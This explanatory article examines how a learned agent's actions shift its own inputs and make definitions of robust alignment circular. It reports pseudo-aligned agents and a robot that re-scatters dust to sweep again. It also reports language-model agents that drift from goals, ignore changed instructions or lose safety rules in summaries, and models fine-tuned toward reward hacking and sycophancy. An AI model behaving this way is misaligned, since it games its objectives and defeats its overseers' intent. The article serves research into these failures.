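# Distribution shift caused by a learned agent's own actions, and the circularity it brings into definitions of alignment

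## Training objectives, learned objectives and robust alignment

AI alignment is the study of whether an AI system pursues the aims its designers intended. To build a system that learns, engineers choose a scoring rule and let a training procedure adjust the system until it scores well. A system that scores well in training can still pursue a different objective in new situations. Alignment researchers therefore usually call a system "robustly aligned" only if its learned objective agrees with the scoring rule on new inputs as well as old ones. This definition becomes circular when the system acts in the world, because its actions partly determine its later inputs, and those actions depend on the objective being evaluated.

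### Training, policies and distributions

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it. These numbers are its parameters, and the usual symbol for all of them together is θ. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, takes a program that tells cats from dogs. A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels comes to 30,000 numbers, three per pixel, and the model turns these into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. Training begins with some θ, measures how wrong the answers are on a collection of labelled photographs, and shifts θ a little in the direction that reduces the error. If J(θ) is the measure of error, known as the cost or loss function, each step is

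Δθ = −ε ∂J/∂θ

where ε is a small number that sets the step size. Many such steps amount to a search through possible settings of θ for one with a low cost. Some of the photographs have to stay out of the search, as a test set, because a model could simply memorise the ones it trained on and fail on everything else.

For a system that acts, the function that training produces is a *policy*: a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every input. Hanada writes π_θ(y|x) for the probability that a language model with parameters θ answers prompt x with response y. With R(x, y) as the reward for that response, the model's average reward on the prompt is

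R̄(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) R(x, y)

and reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, changes θ so as to raise it.

Nobody judges a model on a single prompt, though. An *input distribution* gives the frequency of every input, and the overall score is an average weighted by those frequencies. If P(x) is the frequency of input x, the score of θ under P is

Σ_x P(x) Σ_y π_θ(y|x) R(x, y).

Changing the data distribution P changes the score, even if the model and the reward stay the same. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) therefore treat the distribution as part of the training target, alongside the loss function. Their example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. Suppose model A imitates people slightly better than model B on wide roads but much worse in rare emergencies, where it might assign a 50% probability to hitting an obstacle.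 Emergencies make up so little of the data that A can have the better average score, even though the loss function penalises collisions.

### Base, mesa- and behavioural objectives

The usual names for the objectives involved come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper first defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search, although the person who designed it was one.

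By this definition the training procedure is an optimizer, since it searches through settings of θ. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer and its criterion the *base objective*, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected total reward. If the trained network also runs a search of its own, for instance by predicting where several routes through a maze lead and taking the best, it is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" from a Greek word for below, as the opposite of "meta"). The criterion by which it ranks its options is its *mesa-objective*. It is whatever objective the training procedure happened to find, without a programmer specifying it, that gave good results in the training environment.

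Hubinger and colleagues draw an analogy to biological evolution, which selects organisms roughly by how well they pass on their genes. Evolution produced human brains, which plan and choose, but people mostly do not plan to spread their genes, and some decide to have no children. They offer the analogy only as an illustration and warn that it does not hold up under close scrutiny.

The *behavioural objective* is the objective that a system appears to optimize, judging by what it does. Hubinger and colleagues define it more precisely as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, would recover. Everything trivially has a behavioural objective in this sense, even a bottle cap, so the notion is informative only when behaviour looks like a coherent attempt to bring something about. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement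 Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) propose a test for this. They compare how probable a system's recorded behaviour would be if it came from some reward-seeking agent with how probable it would be if it came from an arbitrary rule, and they treat the system as goal-directed if the first probability is higher on average.

A network's behavioural objective can be estimated without examining its internals, but a mesa-objective is a fact about those internals, and a network that runs no search has none.

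*Risks from Learned Optimization* sums up the relation between the base objective and the mesa-objective in a pair of formulas:

θ* = arg max_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where

π_θ = arg max_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here "arg max" means the choice that makes the following quantity largest, E is an average, and O_base and O_mesa are the base objective and the mesa-objective. In the lower line, the parameters θ are fixed, and the model works out the policy π_θ that scores best by the mesa-objective they encode. In the upper line, the training procedure scores this policy by the base objective and picks the θ whose policy does best.

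O_mesa does not appear in the upper line and affects the base score only through the policy it leads to. Two mesa-objectives that produce the same actions on the training data therefore get the same score, and training on that score does not favor either one.

Hubinger and colleagues point out one idealisation in the formulas, which assume that the model finds the best policy for its objective. A real model may pursue its objective badly. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot's objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence, and it mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes ceases to exist. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists. Its good behaviour comes from a wrong objective together with a wrong belief, and the lower formula does not include the belief.

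More importantly for what follows, the notation also doesn't specify the distribution each expectation E is taken over. For the upper line, the surrounding text implies the training distribution, since the policy only has to do well on the training data. The distribution for the lower line is left unstated, but is presumably over the situations the model itself expects.

### Robust alignment and pseudo-alignment

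Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer *robustly aligned* if its mesa-objective "robustly agree[s] with the base objective across distributions". They call it *pseudo-aligned* if the two objectives agree on past training data but not robustly across possible future data, whether that data turns up in testing, in deployment or in further training. (The glossary at the end of the paper has a slightly different version, in which a robustly aligned system robustly *optimizes* for the base objective across distributions. That describes what the system does, where the main text compares two functions.)

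Their example is an agent that gets a reward for reaching a door in a maze. During training, every door is red. Let O_base be 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise, and let O_alt be 1 if it reaches something red and 0 otherwise. These are effectively the same function in training. The agent then goes into mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors.

| Maze | Agent ends at | O_base | O_alt |
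| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | red door | 1 | 1 |
| Later | blue door | 1 | 0 |
| Later | red object | 0 | 1 |

An agent that learned O_base walks to the blue door, and it is robustly aligned as far as this test goes. An agent that learned O_alt walks just as competently to the red object, and it is pseudo-aligned. (It might also blunder about and reach nothing, which is a failure of ability and tells us little about its objective.)

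Let q be the share of mazes of the later kind, with blue doors and red objects. A competent O_alt agent reaches a door only in the remaining mazes, so its average base score is 1 − q, while a competent O_base agent always scores 1. The two agents are indistinguishable at q = 0, but at q = 1 the O_alt agent scores 0. Only the mix of mazes differs between these cases, since the agent's parameters and objective stay the same.

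Whether an agent counts as robustly aligned depends on which q we use. The 2019 definitions mention distributions and "possible future data", but Hubinger and colleagues do not say which distributions count or what determines them. If all conceivable distributions count, a single blue-door maze is enough to make the O_alt agent pseudo-aligned. That seems right, but the standard is then extremely strict. Hubinger and colleagues note that a network unable to represent the base objective exactly will not be perfectly robustly aligned even when it is as aligned as it can be. If only the inputs that actually arrive in deployment count, a system might meet the standard, but so would an O_alt agent that never encounters a blue door. Hubinger's follow-up post, *More variations on pseudo-alignment*, describes pseudo-alignment as misalignment "off-distribution", which excludes the training distribution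 but does not specify which others count.

Researchers have since built versions of the red-door case. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 runs, not counting those where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. When the alternative to the yellow gem was a green line, many agents preferred the green line. A screen makes yellow out of red and green light, and the agents receive those channels separately, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line through the green channel alone and then go for a green line too. An agent can therefore choose a yellow gem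 over a red line without having learned "reach something yellow". Which channel an agent came to rely on could depend only on the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a training run's starting point.

An agent's behaviour can still be predictable outside its training distribution. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents on coloured shapes, some on one goal object and others on two in succession, and then offered each agent every pairing of 24 objects. They fitted a single score to each object for each agent, and in 89.73% of held-out pairs these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the gem result, and a preference for features of the first goal persisted after training on the second.

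These experiments used small networks in toy mazes, and they are evidence only about behavioural objectives. None of them tested for a search or a mesa-objective inside the agent, and Langosco and colleagues concede that more than one objective may fit the behaviour they saw. The results still support the central claim of the 2019 paper well, because the agents stayed competent in new mazes while their apparent goal no longer matched the reward. The mix of training data also mattered a great deal. In another of the Langosco experiments, a platform game in which the agent should collect a coin, the coin was always at the far right of the level during training, and the agent learned to run right and ignore coins placed elsewhere. Moving the coin to a random spot in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

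### Ordinary distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is a mismatch between the training distribution and the distribution a system encounters afterwards. For example, a program that predicts road accidents from traffic and road conditions might be trained on summer data and then used in winter. Braking distances are longer in winter, and combinations of speed and road surface that were rare in the training data become common. The program may well do worse, but it did not cause the shift.

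In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) measured the size of such effects on industrial data, including data from the Yandex weather service. They trained temperature and precipitation models on measurements taken in tropical, dry and mild temperate climates between September 2018 and early April 2019, then tested them on snow and polar climates from May to July 2019. The root-mean-square error in temperature rose from 1.52 to 2.37 degrees Celsius, and accuracy in classifying precipitation fell from 68.2% to 46.7%. The precipitation models still did better than always guessing the most common class, which would have scored 37.9% on the familiar data and 30.0% on the new data, but by a much smaller margin.

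The same collection includes a task closer to the accident predictor. Each example is a ten-second recording of traffic. The model is given the first five seconds and predicts where the vehicles go in the next five. Models trained on dry Moscow streets did worse on scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor and in rain or snow. For one ensemble of five models, the average error in position rose by about 30%. The traffic was recorded before the model made any predictions, so the predictions could not affect where the vehicles went.

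In both tasks, the new distribution is the same whichever model is being tested. The polar climate does not depend on θ, so evaluation is simple in principle, though it may be hard to do well. Engineers collect data from the new conditions, run every candidate model on it and compare the scores. Similarly, the value of q in the maze is set before the agent enters.

An agent that can rearrange its surroundings can change the distribution of its own inputs. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the example of a cleaning robot that optimizes the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. In training, this objective works as well as wanting clean floors. In deployment, the robot finds that it can scatter the dust back and sweep again, and it does. Dusty floors are now common in its input because of the same objective that testing on those inputs was meant to evaluate. This raises the question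 of how the definition of robust alignment applies when the system's own actions bring about the new inputs.

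## How an agent's actions change its later inputs

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift, or *auto-induced shift* for short, as a change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the data. The dust scattered by the cleaning robot is an example. The winter roads that the accident predictor met are an outside change, because they would have occurred even without the predictor.

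### The definition and some test cases

The words "even without the algorithm" imply a comparison between two courses of events. Let P_θ(x, y) be the frequency of input x together with outcome y while a model with parameters θ is in use. Let P_0(x, y) be what that frequency would have been over the same period if nobody had switched the model on. The model causes an auto-induced shift when P_θ differs from P_0.

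Comparing the data before and after deployment is not enough. Snow makes January's data different from September's, but it does so with or without the model, so P_θ and P_0 remain equal. The opposite can happen too. If a controller heats a greenhouse to 20 degrees through a cold week, its temperature readings are the same on Friday as on Monday, but without the heating they would have fallen. (Krueger and colleagues speak of change over time, so the greenhouse is a borderline case on their wording.)

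The baseline is harder to choose for a robot, because a robot that is switched off has no inputs. P_0 then has to come from some other policy, such as one that sweeps the floor and leaves the dust in the bin, and the size of the shift depends on which policy is used.

The joint frequency splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

A system can change P(x), the distribution of inputs, or P(y | x), the probability of outcome y given input x. The first change is called *covariate shift* and the second *concept shift*.

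Krueger and colleagues give the example of a device that warns drivers of an imminent collision. The input is the traffic scene, and the outcome is whether a crash follows. If the device flags 100 scenes that would all have ended in a crash, and 95 of the drivers brake in time, the probability of a crash in those scenes drops from 1 to 0.05. The device has caused a large concept shift. It would seem terrible if judged only on accuracy, because 95 of its 100 predictions were false. Krueger and colleagues call such predictions self-refuting. They consider this shift desirable because the goal is fewer collisions, so the term "auto-induced shift" does not imply that anything has gone wrong.

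A news recommender can change the mix of its inputs by driving some readers away. For example, a site might have 500 readers with extreme views, who click on 80% of inflammatory articles, and 500 moderates, who click on 20%. A program that shows everyone inflammatory articles and always predicts a click is right 50% of the time. If three quarters of the moderates then leave, the same program is right 68% of the time, though it has learned nothing. Krueger and colleagues argue, without the numbers, that such self-selection can look like an improvement in performance from the recommender's side.

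The site can also change the tastes of the readers who stay. A reader with the same recorded features then clicks on different articles than before, which is a change in P(y | x). Whether a change of taste counts as a change in P(x) or P(y | x) depends on what the site records. If the input includes the reader's last fifty clicks, a new taste soon changes the input too.

Krueger and colleagues take the last case from a 2015 paper by Caruana and others. A model trained on patient records predicted that pneumonia was less dangerous for people with asthma than for other patients. The records did show this pattern, but only because asthma patients had received more aggressive care. If doctors relied on the prediction and treated these patients less aggressively, more of them would do badly, and the prediction would be wrong. The model would cause this shift only if people acted on its predictions.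 The collision device could develop the same error if its makers retrained it on its own successes, because it would learn that the scenes it had flagged were mostly safe. As a remedy, Schulam and Saria proposed in 2017 to predict how a patient would fare under a specified treatment. That prediction can remain correct when doctors change how they treat patients.

### Two senses of "shift"

Many researchers in reinforcement learning would not call the robot's dust a distribution shift. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, break one step of interaction into five factors:

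p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

Here s is the state of the environment, o what the agent observes, a its action, s′ the next state and r the reward. Each factor comes from its own mechanism, such as the camera that turns a state into an observation or the physics that turns an action into a new state. Wibowo and colleagues say a distributional shift occurs only if at least one of these mechanisms changes. For example, obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule keep changing the agent's observations without causing a shift, but a shift occurs if they start to move at random. Updates to the policy's parameters θ do not count as a shift, and neither do the new states that the agent reaches as a result.

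On this view, the robot's dust is not a shift, because scattering dust always had the same effect on a floor and the robot has only started doing it. Others use "shift" more loosely. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, uses the term "policy-induced distribution shift" for cases where a robot's own actions lead it into states that its training data did not cover. Wibowo and colleagues regard the similar mismatch between a fixed dataset and the policy learned from it as a problem of data coverage.

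| Case | Did the system cause it? | Did a mechanism change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snow covers the roads | No | Yes |
| The robot scatters dust | Yes | No |
| Readers leave; their loyalty is part of the state | Yes | No |
| Readers leave; every visit is an independent draw | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows describe the same events. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender, the state includes how loyal each type of reader is, and a fixed rule updates that loyalty. No mechanism changes, so there is no shift in the narrow sense. An engineer who models every visit as an independent draw from a fixed population will see the population change and call it a shift. Part of the dispute is therefore about how much of the world to include in the state.

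The narrow sense helps make claims about robustness precise. Wibowo and colleagues cite results for a simulated running robot whose policy scored 5,751 points under normal conditions. Random noise on its observations cut the score to 901, while noise of the same nominal size on its actions cut it only to 3,790. Calling this policy "robust to distribution shift", or not robust, is uninformative without saying which mechanism changed.

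The broad sense of distribution shift is better suited to judging whether a test resembles the inputs a system will meet, because a test set becomes unrepresentative when the agent moves into new states, just as it does when the rules of the environment change. Robust alignment concerns agreement on whatever inputs arrive, so it needs the broad sense. Auto-induced shift uses the broad sense by definition.

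### Separating self-caused drift from outside drift

In practice both causes affect the same data, and an engineer sees only that the data have changed. Wibowo and colleagues leave identifying an unknown source as an open problem, and they give an example of how hard it can be. An agent starts on the left side of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but the camera is now mirrored. The agent observes "left" 70% of the time in both periods, although two mechanisms have changed. It may not be able to detect the changes until it moves and sees itself go the wrong way.

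*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) intervenes to find what causes change in the stream of cases that a classifier labels. It uses "performative drift" for change caused by a deployed model's predictions and "intrinsic drift" for change from any other source. Performative drift can be self-fulfilling, where a certain prediction makes similar cases more common, as may happen in automated trading. It can also be self-defeating, where the prediction makes similar cases rarer, for example because fraudsters stop using a trick that a detector catches.

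One method for detecting whether a model's predictions influence future cases temporarily replaces the model with an arbitrary rule. The rule divides the range of an input feature into bands and labels them alternately 0 and 1. After a fixed number of cases, the labels are swapped. For each period between swaps, the method measures whether cases of each class have become more or less common. A statistical test then compares the periods in which the class received its correct label with those in which it did not. If predictions have no influence on future cases, the growth of a class should not depend on which label it received. Drift from outside causes should not follow the swaps.

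Gower-Winter and colleagues tested this on artificial streams of 100,000 cases because they knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected performative drift. Detection was more reliable with longer periods between swaps, and with short periods the method missed weak loops. When there was no performative drift, it still raised an alarm in 0% to 20% of runs, which is high for a statistical test with a threshold of 0.01. The larger limitation is that the method assigns some labels arbitrarily, in a checkerboard pattern. That may be acceptable in a spam filter, but no hospital would assign pneumonia risks that way, so the method is least usable where self-caused drift matters most.

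### Within a task: errors that compound

Auto-induced shift can build up in seconds. In a task with many steps, the state at each step depends on the earlier actions, so every policy has its own frequency of visited states. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write d_π^t for the distribution of states at step t if policy π has chosen all the actions before it. The average over a task of T steps is

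d_π = (1/T) Σ_t d_π^t

They are concerned with imitation learning, in which a learner tries to choose the same actions as an expert, π*. If ℓ(s, π) is the learner's error in state s, the best policy is

π̂ = arg min_π E_{s∼d_π}[ℓ(s, π)]

In this formula, π is the policy being tested and also determines the states it is tested on. Behaviour cloning, the usual approach, avoids this by training only on the states in the expert's demonstrations, which amounts to replacing d_π with d_π*.

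Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a learner's extra cost relative to the expert it imitates can grow with the square of the task length. If the learner errs with average probability ε on the expert's states, and each step costs at most 1, its total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

Suppose ε is 0.001 and the task has 100 steps. A learner that always faced the expert's states would make 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 errors per attempt on average, while the bound is 10. A learner could reach 10 if it went wrong 10% of the time on the first step and never anywhere else on the expert's path. Its average error on the expert's states would still be 0.001, but a wrong first step could take it to states the expert never visited, where it might make an error at every remaining step. It would then make 100 errors in 10% of attempts,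 or 10 on average. If the error were spread evenly over the steps and the learner could not recover, the expected number would be about 4.9. In a task of 200 steps, the average for a learner that always faces the expert's states doubles to 0.2, and the bound quadruples to 40.

Ross and colleagues saw the effect in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A simple steering program trained on a human player's laps kept driving off the track. Adding more laps by the same player did not help, because the laps were all much alike and a good lap contains little information about how to get back from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning algorithm that always jumped well before an obstacle. Its imitator often got stuck against obstacles, a position that did not appear in its training data.

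The remedy is to collect data in the states the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (for Dataset Aggregation), first trains the learner on demonstrations and then lets it act. The expert labels each state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken. The learner then trains again on all the data collected so far, including these labels. After 15 rounds, with about one lap of data per round, the kart no longer fell off the track.

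In theory, the extra cost under DAgger is about uTε, where ε is now the error on the states the learner itself visits, and u is the most that a single mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. With u = 1, the example above again gives about 0.1 errors. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

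The size of the problem also depends on how much of its input the learner controls. In a handwriting task from the same paper, the program read a word letter by letter, and its only influence on each input was its guess at the previous letter. It got 83.6% of characters right with standard training and 85.5% with DAgger, a much smaller difference than in the games.

Later research has narrowed down when compounding is severe. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), it is fairly mild in tasks with discrete states and actions, where Foster and others found in 2024 that a different loss function may remove the dependence on task length. In continuous control, such as moving a robot arm, errors can grow exponentially, and Simchowitz and others showed in 2025 that changing the learning procedure cannot prevent this.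 *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports a strong dependence on task length for behaviour cloning and a weaker one for DAgger. The paper compares this result with earlier experiments and suggests that the main cause is the learner's inability to represent the expert's policy exactly, more than a shortage of demonstrations.

Roboticists still use DAgger, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a standard method. Another common technique is to have the robot execute a block of actions from a single observation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found on 90 simulated manipulation tasks that the blocks are not essential, since a policy that chose one action at a time from an observation several steps old did as well or better. They attribute part of the benefit to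 reduced compounding of errors. A plausible reason is that an old observation does not yet reflect the robot's latest mistakes.

A policy's own states are not always worse for it than the expert's. Wang and Yang (2026), in *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training*, write the change in a fixed policy's average error as

Δ = ∫ [d_dep(h) − d_E(h)] ℓ_π(h) dh

where h is the history up to the moment of decision, and d_dep and d_E are the frequencies of histories in deployment and in the expert's data. The result is negative if deployment favours histories on which the policy does well. A driving program that is poor at sharp bends will score better in use than in testing if it drives itself onto straight roads.

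### Language-model agents that read their own output

A language-model agent usually works from a running transcript, so its past actions are part of its next input. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using a simulated investment fund. The agent's standing instruction was to maximise profit, while a stream of messages pressed it to favour companies with low emissions. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from the profit goal, while the newer models hardly drifted. When the newer models took over a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the profit goal.

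In that experiment another agent had written the misleading transcript, but a further test used each model's own transcript. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its standing instruction to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, and the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers mostly did too. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the failing models overlooked the new instruction or chose to stay consistent with their earlier behaviour. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the failures varied widely between model families, so they are weak evidence about current agents.

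On long tasks, an agent can also change its later inputs by summarizing its own transcript. Many agents do this when the transcript grows too long, then continue from the summary. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes how this can silently delete safety rules that the agent received at the start. A summary that keeps only what has been relevant to the task can leave out a rule that has not come up yet.

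Agents with a lasting memory carry the effect from one task to the next. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) expresses the loop in two equations:

a_t = π_θ(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)

The agent chooses action a_t from the current input x_t, its goals g_t and whatever the function R retrieves from memory M_t. The function U then writes the action and its results (o_t and r_t) into memory, where they can influence later choices. The agent's behaviour can therefore drift even though its parameters θ never change, and a single bad memory entry may affect many later steps.

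*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) measured how a driving agent's stored mistakes affected its later performance. It compared the agent's ordinary memory of past runs with an error-free version, in which the correct trajectory replaced the agent's own. The agent performed worse with the ordinary memory under every strategy tested for choosing what to store.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a subtler problem, which they call error reproduction. Many agents store general lessons as well as records of past runs. A wrong lesson affects how the agent acts, and the record of that run then becomes material for new lessons, which may repeat the mistake. Deleting the wrong lesson does not remove the records of the runs it influenced. Wang and colleagues compared several designs over ten rounds of memory updates. The table gives the percentage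 of unseen tasks that agents built on three models solved in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks.

| What the agent keeps | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 9.4 | 27.2 | 44.2 |
| Records of past runs | 20.0 | 43.8 | 51.7 |
| Lessons | 18.9 | 34.0 | 46.7 |
| Records and lessons | 7.2 | 36.3 | 56.3 |
| Records, with lessons written afresh for each task and then discarded | 30.6 | 52.6 | 54.1 |

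Keeping both records and lessons was worse than keeping nothing for the Llama model but was the best design for Gemma, so the paper's title is too sweeping. Across the study's three sets of tasks, adding lessons to records lowered the success rate in seven of nine comparisons, although one of the seven was within the noise. The success rates alone do not show that errors reproduced themselves, since the lessons might simply have been unhelpful. Wang and colleagues found that flawed lessons tended to be associated with later flawed lessons, which fits their explanation but does not prove it. Their design does not break the loop completely, because the temporary lessons still influence the runs that the agent stores.

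### Across users: changing audiences and tastes

A recommender's inputs come from people, so it can cause a shift by changing who uses it or what its users like. Krueger and colleagues built a small simulation with both effects. At each step the simulation draws a user, and more loyal types of user are more likely to appear. The recommender chooses which kind of article to put at the top, and the user clicks on an article based on their interests. The user's type then becomes more or less loyal depending on how much it likes the top article, and its interest in that kind of article always goes up.

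After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up the whole audience. This is unsurprising, since Krueger and colleagues wrote both kinds of drift into the rules and say so. The simulation shows how quickly two modest assumptions can turn a mixed audience into a uniform one, but it is no evidence that real users behave like this. (Whether a recommender learns to exploit such drift is a separate question.)

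The rule about rising interest has some empirical basis. Krueger and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Pennycook and others, in which people who had seen a fake news story later rated it as more accurate, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The study measured a change in belief, and Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming people who find a story more believable will also want more stories like it.

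### Across retraining: models that learn from their own labels

A model's outputs can also become the training data for its next version. This is now common with language models, because a model's own answers are much cheaper than human ones. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, examined what it does to a model that already has a fault. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to have one of four faults:

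- reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored
- emergent misalignment, a broad tendency to harmful answers that arises from narrow training, for example on risky financial advice
- sycophancy, in the form of agreeing with a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem
- reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews

In most of the experiments, each faulty model then wrote answers to new prompts, and Africa and Mani used several methods to select or improve those answers before training the model further on them. One method kept the one of three answers to which the model assigned the highest probability. They also tried two methods that directly train a model to respond in the same way to different versions of a prompt.

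Across 602 runs, the effect of training a model on its own answers depended heavily on the fault. Emergent misalignment decreased in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%. Reliance on the misleading pattern decreased in half of the runs, as expected by chance. Sycophancy decreased in only 25% of runs and increased in most. Africa and Mani suggest that this training strengthens stable behaviour and weakens erratic behaviour. The sycophantic answers all followed a similar template of praise and agreement, while the reward-hacking answers varied widely.

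The evidence is mixed on whether the selection step is responsible, with the methods happening to prefer bad answers or good ones. In most cases, an answer's score was almost unrelated to whether it was misaligned, and in one experiment on reward hacking, training on a single unselected answer worked about as well as choosing the best of several. Africa and Mani conclude that the main driver is probably a shift in the distribution of labels, meaning that the answers used for training differ as a whole from what the model would normally produce. But in a control experiment where models trained on their single most likely answer, with no selection, reward hacking still tended to fall and sycophancy did not rise, so selecting or revising the answers does seem to matter for sycophancy.

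Sycophancy also rose by about 20 percentage points on average in base Llama models but hardly changed in versions already trained on human feedback. Africa and Mani induced all the faults deliberately, so it is uncertain whether accidental faults would respond the same way. Their models also went through the loop only once, whereas a developer who retrains regularly would repeat it many times.

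## Where the definition of robust alignment becomes circular

A system that changes its own inputs also changes the test that decides whether it is robustly aligned. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Whether a system is robustly aligned depends on how well its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the inputs it meets in deployment.
2. The inputs it meets in deployment depend on its policy.
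3. Its policy depends on its mesa-objective.

It follows that the inputs that decide whether a mesa-objective passes depend on that same mesa-objective.

To write this as a formula, let a(θ, x) be 1 if the model with parameters θ responds to input x with an action that the base objective recommends, and 0 if it does not. For any input distribution P, the share of inputs on which the model acts as the base objective recommends is

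A(θ, P) = Σ_x P(x) a(θ, x)

Let D(θ) be the input distribution that results when the model with parameters θ is deployed. Judging the model in deployment means setting P = D(θ), which gives A(θ, D(θ)). The parameters θ, which encode the mesa-objective, now help determine the inputs on which they are tested.

### Are the premises true?

The premise about deployment is the easiest to dispute. On the strictest reading, the test covers every conceivable input, so the agent's actions cannot change it. But in practice, researchers look for failures in particular environments. Langosco and colleagues say that a policy undergoes *goal misgeneralization* if it gets little reward in a new environment while acting like a goal-directed agent, and they assess this on the trajectories that the policy itself produces there. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also look at a model's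 behaviour in a particular test setting, and count a failure if the model is capable of the intended goal there but its behaviour fits some other goal instead.

Hubinger faced the same choice in 2020, when defining optimal performance given unlimited data. A reader suggested counting every input that the model could ever encounter. Hubinger thought this was harder to define, because it relies on a counterfactual, and settled for every input that the model actually receives. For reinforcement learning, that meant acting optimally in the environment the model actually experiences, including during deployment, which Hubinger agreed was tricky. The inputs a model actually receives are a definite set, but they depend on the model's own choices. Counting every input it could receive would remove that dependence, but that set is hard to specify.

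The premise that inputs depend on the policy holds for any system that acts, though the effect may be small, as it was for the program that read handwriting letter by letter. It is possible to get round it by changing what counts as an input. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) models the move from training to deployment as a change in the distribution of levels, where a level is a whole environment, such as a maze with its doors and walls. In some levels the true goal and a proxy for it come apart. These make up a fraction α of the levels in training and a larger fraction β in deployment, and the case of most interest has α near 0 and β near 1. The agent cannot influence either fraction. (The share q of mazes with blue doors and red objects was a number of this kind.)

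Defining the distribution over levels stops it from depending on the policy, but the evaluation still depends on the policy because the agent's actions determine which states it reaches within a level. This approach also works only if something other than the agent chooses the levels. A robot that spends years in one building has a single level, and a news site that drives away moderate readers changes which readers it deals with next.

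The premise that the policy depends on the mesa-objective follows from the formulas in the 2019 paper, where a model's policy is the one that does best by its mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues add that after training, the base objective no longer influences what the model does. A model's beliefs and abilities also affect its policy, but the argument requires only that the mesa-objective be one of the influences.

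Agents with different mesa-objectives can still face the same test. In one of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that maximises button presses and an agent that maximises lamplight will both press the button as often as they can, so they produce the same test inputs.

In other cases a slight change of objective changes the inputs almost completely. The main example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) has a common state, an instrumental goal that is useful only as a means, and a terminal goal, which is what people want. Each policy has its own stationary distribution, the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. The terminal goal is so hard to reach that no policy can be there often. If the agent's reward function gives the instrumental goal even a small value of its own, the best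 policy under that function is to stay at the instrumental goal, so the agent stops trying to reach the terminal goal.

A system that runs no internal search has no mesa-objective, so the premise has to be about its behavioural objective. This makes the dependence worse, because the inputs the system receives then influence both the test and the objective being tested. Shah and colleagues attribute goals to a model from its behaviour in a setting, without requiring it to represent any goal internally. They note that their definition gives no unique goal, because the goals that fit may differ between settings.

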